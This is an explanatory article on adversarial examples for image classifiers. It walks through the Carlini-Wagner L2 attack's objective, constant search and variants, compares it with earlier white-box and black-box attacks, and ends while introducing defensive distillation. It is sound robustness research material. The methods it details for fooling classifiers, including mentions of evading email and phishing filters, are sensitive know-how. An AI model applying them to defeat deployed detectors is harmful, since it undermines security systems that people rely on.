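# The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack as a reference point for black-box adversarial attacks, and white-box strength as an upper bound

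## Adversarial examples, distortion and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. With images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. In one example from *DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, a photograph of a whale looks the same after the change, but the classifier now labels it a turtle. Researchers call the methods for finding such changes adversarial attacks, and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is among the best known. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it for an attacker who has the classifier's complete internals. It has since become the usual point of comparison for black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs.

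### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture has one number per pixel, giving its brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a 28×28 digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, is a list of 784 numbers. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so a 299×299 input to Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, is a list of 268,203 numbers.

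From this list $x$ the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label, $C(x)$, is the class with the largest probability. This is also the class with the largest logit, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

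The gradient of one of these outputs, say the logit for "turtle", has one entry for each pixel, which gives how fast the output would rise if that pixel alone got slightly brighter. Among all tiny changes of the same Euclidean length, the one that points along the gradient raises the output most. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, but it requires the network's weights.

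The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, compared deliberate changes with random noise on a small network for handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, while changes computed for that network averaged 0.058 per pixel and made it misclassify every image.

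In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Changing every value by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total change grows with the number of values, even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. For an input as large as Inception v3's, changing each value by 1/255 (one brightness level in an ordinary image file) shifts the sum by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random noise has no such effect because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Goodfellow et al. hypothesized that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same method to work, and their experiments mostly supported this.

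### Which wrong label

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change for an image is the smallest of its targeted changes across all wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner therefore report figures for each attack with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. The gap between these figures can be wide, so comparing an untargeted result from one paper with a targeted result from another can be badly misleading about both attacks.

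An image that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change, so including even a few such images can lower the average distortion. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that evaluations in this field start from images the classifier labels correctly.

### How large a change is

Write $\delta$ for the list of pixel changes. The literature mostly uses three measures of its size, all from the family of $L_p$ norms:

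- L0 counts the pixels that differ at all.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square each change, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

They can disagree completely. Each of these changes to a 28×28 grey-scale digit has an L2 norm of 1:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 pixels each move by 0.1 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
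| All 784 pixels each move by about 0.036 | 784 | 1.0 | 0.036 |

An attack that keeps L0 small changes only a few pixels, but may change them drastically, while one that keeps L∞ small may change every pixel, but only slightly. L2 is a compromise between the two. From here on, "distortion" means the L2 norm of the change to the image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, unless another norm is specified.

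L2 figures are not always directly comparable. They grow with the size of the image, so a uniform shift of 0.01 measures 0.28 on an MNIST digit and about 5.2 on an input to Inception v3. Some papers also divide the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the square root. The 0.058 that Szegedy and colleagues report was calculated this way and corresponds to an L2 distortion of about 1.6.

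### Two questions an attack can answer

A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that works. In the untargeted case the problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) \neq C(x) \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The size of the solution is the minimum distortion for that image.

For a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give an exact formula for the smallest change that switches the class, leaving out the condition that the result be a valid image. The shortest path to the other class runs along $w$, which is also the gradient, and its length is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. If the score is 3 and $w$ has length 6, a change of 0.5 reaches the boundary. Deep networks have no such formula. Szegedy and colleagues call the exact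 computation a hard problem in general and use an approximation, as practical attacks on deep networks have done since. The change these attacks return switches the class, but a smaller one may do so too.

A fixed-budget attack instead sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the distortion and looks for any success within it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 and studies filters for malicious PDF files, gives a good reason to prefer this approach. A file that only just crosses the decision boundary stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little, so an attacker with distortion left in the budget should use it to make the filter confidently wrong.

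Minimum-distortion papers therefore report a mean or median distance, while fixed-budget papers report a success rate or its complement, the share of images that the classifier still gets right. Given the distortion an attack needed on each image, one can calculate its success rate under any budget by counting how many images fall within it. For the reverse, *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, runs fixed-budget attacks repeatedly to search for the smallest budget at which they succeed. Still, an attack that does well on one measure may be mediocre on the other. Suya and colleagues found that black-box attacks that estimate the gradient are better at reducing the size of a change, while attacks that don't estimate it tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in L∞.

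### What the attacker can see

White-box access gives an attacker the most information, because the attacker has the weights and can compute the exact gradient of any output. Anyone can have this access to a trained network once it is published. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, ran their attack on a pretrained copy of Inception v3. Commercial systems seldom reveal this much, and NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, says the main reason for studying white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

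With score-based access, the attacker submits an image and receives the model's confidence scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of Clarifai's filter for indecent images, which returned a probability for any picture and at the time cost upwards of 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Scores are enough to estimate a gradient. The attacker queries the model with one pixel made slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and uses the difference in scores to estimate the slope for that pixel. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that repeating this for each of Inception v3's 268,203 inputs would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. At Clarifai's price that comes to nearly 1,300 dollars, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Much of the later work on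 score-based attacks therefore tries to reduce the number of queries.

Decision-based access gives the attacker only the label. Google Photos attached labels to uploaded pictures without any scores, and a face-recognition tool may answer only "match" or "no match". Estimating the slope one pixel at a time fails here because a tiny change to one pixel almost never flips the label, so the measured slope is almost always zero. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) instead start with an image that already has the wrong label, however different it looks, and move it towards the original for as long as it keeps that label. They thought decision-based access was the most relevant case in practice because deployed systems rarely reveal scores.

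The last kind of attacker cannot query the target at all. Someone who sends malware to a victim, for example, cannot test it on the victim's filter first. This attacker is left with a transfer attack, which means training or borrowing a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and hoping the result also fools the target. When Szegedy and colleagues moved adversarial digits between six models, the second model misclassified anywhere from 2% to 87% of them. NIST also records a case outside the laboratory, in which researchers trained a model to imitate the email filter of the security company Proofpoint and then evaded the filter.

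*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, uses the same division into score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks. These categories are not strict. Google's Cloud Vision service, for example, returned scores for only some of the top classes. An attacker who can query the target can also use the queries to improve a substitute model, which makes the attack a hybrid. Even unlimited queries are realistic in some settings. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own machine, inside an encrypted enclave that hides its weights.

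Ilyas and colleagues measured what each loss of information costs. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 throughout, and varied only what the attacker got back:

| Feedback per query | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the table, poor feedback hardly lowered the success rate, but it multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000, and all the results come from one group's methods in 2018. Query counts have fallen far since then, and according to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

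(Criminals may skip all of this. In a study that NIST describes, researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The people behind those had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no optimisation involved.)

### The attacks that came before

Carlini and Wagner had several white-box attacks to improve on, with different aims. The oldest, from Szegedy and colleagues, is called L-BFGS after its optimisation routine. It minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on the attacker's target label, and repeats this with different weights to search for the smallest change that succeeds. It aims for a small L2 distortion but is slow. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x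 J)$, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the training loss $J$. It suits the L∞ norm and is designed to be fast, so that people can produce adversarial examples in bulk and train on them. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest boundary with a version of the formula above, and repeats until the label changes. It is untargeted and designed to estimate the minimum L2 distortion quickly. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) also describes a saliency-map attack that alters pixels one at a time to keep L0 low.

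Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool, L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. DeepFool needed an average change of 2.3% of the image's L2 norm and took 1.1 seconds per image. L-BFGS needed 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. The fast gradient sign method needed 12% and took 0.18 seconds. The 12% figure is a little unfair, because the method was not designed for L2 and they used one $\epsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. They acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

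All of these attacks follow the gradient, as does the one Carlini and Wagner designed to outperform them. An attacker who can only query the classifier has to look for the same small changes with much less information. If the attacker finds one with a distortion of 1.5, that number means little by itself, because the minimum distortion for that image is usually unknown. It could be close to 1.5 or only 0.5. Judging an attack that doesn't use the gradient therefore requires something to compare its distortion with.

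## How the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack works

The Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted, so it looks for the smallest change to the image $x$ that produces a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The attack is similar in plan to the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which includes the condition on the label in the quantity to minimise. Carlini and Wagner kept that plan but reconsidered how to measure progress towards the target, how to keep the pixel values valid, which optimiser to use, and how to balance keeping the change small against making the attack succeed.

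### Turning the label into a penalty

Gradient descent minimises a function by taking many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the function fastest. It works very well for training neural networks, and in their slides Carlini and Wagner ask why it shouldn't work for breaking them too. The difficulty is that the label's slope is zero almost everywhere, as in a decision-based attack, so it gives no hint of where the boundary lies. Minimising the distance alone would return the original image, which has zero distortion but not a label the attacker wants.

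The solution is to find a function $f$ that changes gradually with the image and is zero or less exactly when the label is $t$. The attacker can then drop the condition on the label and solve

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term pulls the image back towards the original, the second pushes it towards the target class, and the constant $c > 0$ sets the balance between them. Squaring the length makes the gradient simpler and doesn't change which successful image is nearest. Carlini and Wagner point out that for some value of $c$, the best solution to this problem is also the best solution to the original one. The attacker still has to find that value and use gradient descent to look for the solution.

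Carlini and Wagner chose this function for $f$, where $x'$ is the changed image:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

In this section, the margin means the difference inside the brackets, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the network assigns the label $t$. The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) is the confidence, which Carlini and Wagner set to 0 for their main results. With this setting, $f$ equals the margin until the attack succeeds and is zero afterwards. Past the boundary, only the distance term contributes to the gradient, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original.

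### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has just two pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.5)$, and there are two classes. Let the margin be

$$m(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.8$$

For this image the margin is $1.8 + 2.0 - 2.8 = 1.0$, so the network gives the original label. The margin's gradient is $(3, 4)$, with length 5. Moving one unit in the opposite direction therefore lowers the margin by 5, so the nearest point on the boundary is $1.0/5 = 0.2$ away, at $(0.48, 0.34)$.

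The attack doesn't know this distance. After moving a distance $d$ in the best direction, with $d$ no greater than 0.2, the quantity it minimises is

$$d^2 + c\,(1 - 5d)$$

The objective's slope is $2d - 5c$, so descent stops at $d = 2.5c$ unless it reaches the boundary first. With $c = 0.04$, it stops at $d = 0.1$, halfway to the boundary. The margin there is still 0.5, and the attack fails because $c$, the weight on success, is too low. The objective is 0.03 at this point, compared with 0.04 both at the original image and on the boundary, so stopping halfway is the best solution for that value of $c$.

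With $c = 0.08$, the smallest value of $c$ that reaches the boundary, descent stops exactly on it at $d = 0.2$. Larger values give the same $d$ because $f$ is flat past the boundary.

(Exactly on the boundary the two classes tie, so in practice $c$ has to be slightly above 0.08. Descent then steps over the boundary, the distance term pulls it back, and it zigzags across. The attack records the closest image that had the target label.)

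### Confidence

An adversarial example found with $\kappa = 0$ is barely misclassified, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that any slight further change may restore the image's original label. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) uses this to detect the attack, by running Carlini-Wagner again on images that may already have been attacked. A clean image is usually some distance from the nearest decision boundary, but an attacked one is right next to it, so the second attack needs a much smaller change. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this distinguished attacked images from clean ones with a score of up to 99.73%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

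A higher $\kappa$ makes the optimiser continue past the boundary until the target's logit exceeds every other class's by $\kappa$. In the two-pixel example, $\kappa = 0.5$ requires a margin of −0.5. The attack reaches that margin at a distance of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and $c$ must be at least 0.12. Higher confidence therefore requires more distortion, so $\kappa = 0$ is the right setting when the aim is the smallest change.

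The extra distortion can be worth it in a transfer attack. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training digits, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The success rate rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. At $\kappa = 20$, the attacked network gives the target class a probability at least 485 million times that of any other class.

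### Seven ways to measure progress

Carlini and Wagner chose the function $f$ above after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random instances. The table gives their results on MNIST with a random target. "Tanh" and "projection" are two methods of keeping pixel values valid, described below. Each cell shows the average distortion and the attack success rate.

| Candidate | What it measures | With tanh | With projection |
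|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 4.35 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | Lead of the strongest other class, in probability | 3.22 (44%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$ | A smoothed version of $f_2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$ | How far the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| $f_5$ | Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
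| $f_6$ | Lead of the strongest other class, in logits | 3.47 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | A smoothed version of $f_6$ | 3.53 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The best function was $f_6$, which is the final $f$ with $\kappa = 0$. The averages for $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ cover only successful attacks. More than half of the $f_2$ attacks failed, presumably the harder ones, so its lower average (3.22, against 3.47 for $f_6$) doesn't show that it is better.

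Carlini and Wagner say the best and worst candidates differ by a factor of three and name cross-entropy as the worst. Their table does show gaps of three or more, but these involve $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with distortion about 20 to 30% above that of $f_6$, depending on the target and the method for keeping pixels valid. The printed formula for $f_1$ also has a sign that would push the image away from the target, and the one for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never above zero. The distortions in the table are about twice the 1.76 that the same paper reports elsewhere for this attack on digits. They may be squared distances, since that is what the attack minimises, but Carlini and Wagner don't say, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact ratios.

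The choice of $f$ matters so much because one fixed $c$ has to balance the two terms all the way from the original image to the boundary, which works only if the gradient of $f$ stays fairly steady. Carlini and Wagner measured how the outputs change along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, for the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability must follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at first and then suddenly steep.

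For an objective based on raw probability, such as $f_4$, no single value of $c$ works well throughout the descent. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. For the image to move at all, $c$ has to be around a million, and the average value that the attack used for $f_4$ was indeed $10^6$. As soon as the image leaves its starting point, the gradient grows sharply and this $c$ becomes far too large, so descent follows whatever direction lowers $f$ fastest and ignores the distance. An objective based on logits doesn't have this problem, because its gradient stays about the same size throughout.

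Carlini and Wagner say the same argument explains the result for cross-entropy, but it fits less well there. The cross-entropy for the target is $-\log F(x')_t$, and its slope with respect to the target's logit is $F(x')_t - 1$. When the target's probability is tiny, this slope is close to −1, so the gradient on the logit is large from the start. A more convincing reason, given in an early draft of their paper, is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the attack has succeeded, which pushes the optimiser further from the original than necessary.

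In the two-pixel example, the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^m)$, and with $c = 0.16$ descent stops exactly on the boundary, at 0.2. Doubling $c$ moves the stopping point to about 0.30, whereas with the logit-based $f$ both values of $c$ give 0.2. A careful search for $c$ limits this overshoot, which may be why cross-entropy was only moderately worse in the experiment.

Because $f$ is computed from logits, Carlini (2016) tells users of the released code to supply a network without its softmax step. The program for the L0 version stops with an error if the outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, a sign that softmax has been applied, unless the user has turned on an option to override this check.

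### Keeping pixel values valid

The remaining condition is that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. L-BFGS-B, the optimiser in the older attack, can enforce such limits itself, but most gradient methods can't. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the limits with those methods.

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips any value that has left the range. This can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because clipping changes the image without updating the momentum.

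Clipped gradient descent leaves the optimiser's values unbounded and clips only the copy that goes into the objective. If a pixel's value drifts up to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and a small change to the 1.3 does not change the output. The gradient for that pixel is zero, so its value can get stuck there even if a darker pixel would be better.

The third method is a change of variables. The attack optimises a new list of numbers $w$, which can take any value, and computes the image from it:

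$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1 and every $w$ gives a valid image. Substituting this into the objective produces the full L2 attack:

$$\min_{w} \left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

This has no conditions left, so any gradient method can handle it.

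Under the change of variables, a completely white or black pixel would need an infinite $w$, so the released code first moves every value towards mid-grey by one part in two million. Even then, a small change to $w$ moves a white or black pixel about a million times less than it moves a mid-grey one, and most pixels in MNIST images are black.

With the best objective, $f_6$, the method of keeping pixel values in range made little difference to the quality of the adversarial examples. For a random target, the average distortion was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping. Plain projection did as well in this test as the tanh substitution, which is the attack's best-known feature.

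Carlini and Wagner tried three optimisers: standard gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable to the recent size of its gradients. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam converged substantially faster (nearly ten times faster, according to the early draft of their paper), so they used it almost exclusively. Its adaptive steps also partly make up for the tiny gradients that the tanh substitution gives black and white pixels.

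### The search for c

On a real network, the right $c$ differs between images, and nobody knows it in advance. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but with larger distortions.

The second finding doesn't follow from the two-pixel example, where any $c$ above 0.08 is equally good because the boundary is a straight line and the direction that lowers $f$ fastest leads directly to the nearest point on it. The boundary of a deep network is curved. With a large $c$, the first steps follow $f$ alone and may reach the boundary some distance from its nearest point. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest $c$ that succeeds, so that both terms influence the descent from the start.

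Carlini and Wagner look for the constant $c$ with a modified binary search. When comparing objectives, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each attack and ran Adam for 10,000 iterations on each value, or 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. Fewer iterations would usually have been enough, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time.

The released program uses the same method with fewer steps. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, set these defaults:

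| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Values of $c$ to try | 9 |
| Iterations for each value | 10,000 |
| First value of $c$ | 0.001 |
| Learning rate (step size) for Adam | 0.01 |
| Confidence $\kappa$ | 0 |
| Type of attack | Targeted |

As long as every attempt fails, the program multiplies $c$ by 10. After the first success it has an upper and a lower limit, and from then on it tries the midpoint between the smallest $c$ that worked and the largest that didn't. On the two-pixel image, if each descent runs to its end, the nine steps go like this:

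| Step | $c$ | Distance reached | Target label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | no |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | no |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.138 | no |
| 5 | 0.0775 | 0.194 | no |
| 6 | 0.0888 | 0.2 | yes |
| 7 | 0.0831 | 0.2 | yes |
| 8 | 0.0803 | 0.2 | yes |
| 9 | 0.0789 | 0.197 | no |

The search converges toward 0.08. The last step fails, but this does no harm because the program keeps the smallest successful change found in any iteration of any step.

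All this makes the attack slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls it impractical for adversarial training, in which a defender repeatedly attacks the network while training it. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a popular software collection of attacks, suggests saving time by fixing $c$ instead of searching for it. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021) keeps the nine search steps but runs only 1,000 iterations in each. According to Carlini, every setting trades strength for speed, so "Carlini-Wagner" results in two papers can come from attacks of quite different strength.

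### What "within 5% of optimal" means

Carlini and Wagner also report how well their rule of taking the smallest successful $c$ performs. The result came within 5% of optimal in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases. They define "optimal" as the solution the attack finds with the best value of $c$, so these figures do not show that the attack comes close to the minimum distortion, which would make it an excellent yardstick.

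Suppose the minimum distortion for some image is 1.0, but descent from the original image always leads to a different part of the boundary. The best $c$ gives a distortion of 1.50, and the smallest successful $c$ gives 1.55. This image counts as within 5% of optimal, although its distortion is 55% above the minimum. The figures show that the rule for choosing $c$ is good, but they do not measure how far the best of these solutions is from the true minimum, which Carlini and Wagner could not compute.

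Rottmann and colleagues proved that when the attack succeeds, it converges to a stationary point on the class boundary, where the pulls of the two terms balance. Beyond the boundary $f$ is flat, so the distance term keeps pulling the image back. Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, and a version of the attack with projection and steadily shrinking steps, so it doesn't strictly apply to Adam with the tanh substitution. More importantly, a stationary point needn't be the nearest point on the boundary, or even close to it, and Rottmann and colleagues say nobody can guarantee in practice that it will be.

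### Random restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner rerun the attack from several random starting points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the smallest distortion found so far, so any better solution must lie inside it. More starting points make the attack less likely to miss a better solution, but they can't rule this out.

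Rounding also complicates the attack. The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack's changes are so small that rounding can erase them, a problem earlier work could mostly ignore because its changes were larger. On Inception v3, the attack's average distortion was 0.32 for the easiest target. If that were spread evenly over all 268,203 values, each would change by about a sixth of one brightness level, and rounding would restore the original image.

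Carlini and Wagner round each pixel value to the nearest level at the end. If rounding spoils the result, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their tests. They report success rates for the rounded images.

*l2_attack.py* includes neither step. It starts every descent from the unchanged image and returns continuous pixel values, so it runs a slightly different attack from the one in the paper. It has fewer chances to escape a local minimum, and the image it returns may no longer be adversarial once its pixel values are rounded for saving to a file.

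### The L0 version

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack to find pixels that don't need to change. At first, it allows every pixel to change. It runs the L2 attack, multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed, and freezes the pixel with the lowest estimate at its original value. Then it runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time. When the L2 attack no longer succeeds, the L0 attack returns the last successful image. Carlini and Wagner found that freezing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The procedure is greedy, and they note that the final set of pixels may not be the smallest possible. To choose $c$, the L0 attack starts with a very low value and doubles it until the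 L2 attack succeeds. The code released by Carlini (2016) in *l0_attack.py* can freeze several pixels per round, whereas the method in the paper freezes one.

### The L∞ version

The L∞ norm does have a gradient almost everywhere, but a nearly useless one, because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The norm penalises only the first, so descent shrinks that one and lets the second grow. Now the second is the largest, and the two swap roles again and again with hardly any progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

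$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

This reduces all the large changes at once. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution, stopping when it can no longer meet the threshold. It chooses $c$ by doubling, as the L0 version does. Reaching a largest change of 0.16, the average for digits with a random target, takes about 18 rounds.

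## Why it came to be treated as the strongest white-box attack

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack's reputation comes from experiments that Carlini and Wagner ran in 2016 and 2017. The attack succeeded on every image tested against an undefended network, needed less distortion than earlier attacks, and still worked on networks with defences that had stopped those attacks. "Strongest" could refer to any of these results, and some are better supported than others. Nobody has proved that the attack finds the smallest possible changes.

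### The comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks with the best published attack for each norm. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, plus 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. They wrote their own versions of DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and iterative gradient sign, which takes many small steps instead of one. For the two sign methods, they searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked on each image. The L2 attacks in this table all succeeded on every image, and the figures are average distortions:

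| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (untargeted) | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Carlini-Wagner, random target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner, hardest target | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

The first two rows are the ones to compare, since DeepFool accepts any wrong label. DeepFool needed about 1.6 times as much distortion as Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, 5 times as much on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as much on ImageNet. (Carlini and Wagner say that their L0 and L2 attacks need 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier ones, which is not quite true of L2 on MNIST.)

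The CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the images may have needed no change in the easiest-target case. The average change for the rest would then be about 0.21 instead of 0.17. The ratio to DeepFool would stay the same if DeepFool's average also counted those images as zero. The comparison also leaves out computing time. To find the easiest target, Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong label (on ImageNet, a random sample of 100) and kept the best result, whereas DeepFool runs once.

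A bigger limitation is that the L2 comparison included only DeepFool. L-BFGS isn't in the table, presumably because DeepFool had already done slightly better, and no earlier attack has an entry for random or hardest targets. The evidence for low distortion is therefore a large improvement over one fast, greedy method. That made Carlini-Wagner the best published L2 attack at the time, but it gives little indication of how much further distortion could be reduced.

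Carlini and Wagner counted any image that received the target label as a success, however large the change, so their 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. With no limit, an attack could in principle turn a 3 into a real 7. Still, some earlier attacks fell short of 100% even by this standard. With random targets, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. It moves in a single direction, so a larger step won't help if the target class doesn't lie that way. The saliency-map attack searches over pairs of pixel values, which would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner recorded it as always failing there, while their own L0 attack always succeeded and changed an average of 48 pixels for the easiest target. Because the Carlini-Wagner attacks never failed, their averages also include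 the hardest images.

The case for calling Carlini-Wagner the strongest attack was much weaker in L∞ than in L2, because the L∞ results were much closer. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, iterative gradient sign found smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, averaging 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are "never worse" than previous ones. On ImageNet with the easiest target, both attacks and the fast gradient sign method tied at 0.004, or about one brightness level. Carlini-Wagner did better with random and hardest targets, but by a wide margin only on ImageNet (0.01 against 0.03 for the hardest).

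### Defensive distillation

The result that drew most attention was the defeat of a defence called defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a method for compressing large networks into small ones. It uses a version of softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the usual calculation:

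$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At $T = 100$, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same size is then trained at the same temperature to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 and deploys the second network. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the probabilities contain information that the labels lack. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. They expected this to produce a smoother network, whose output changes less when the input changes.

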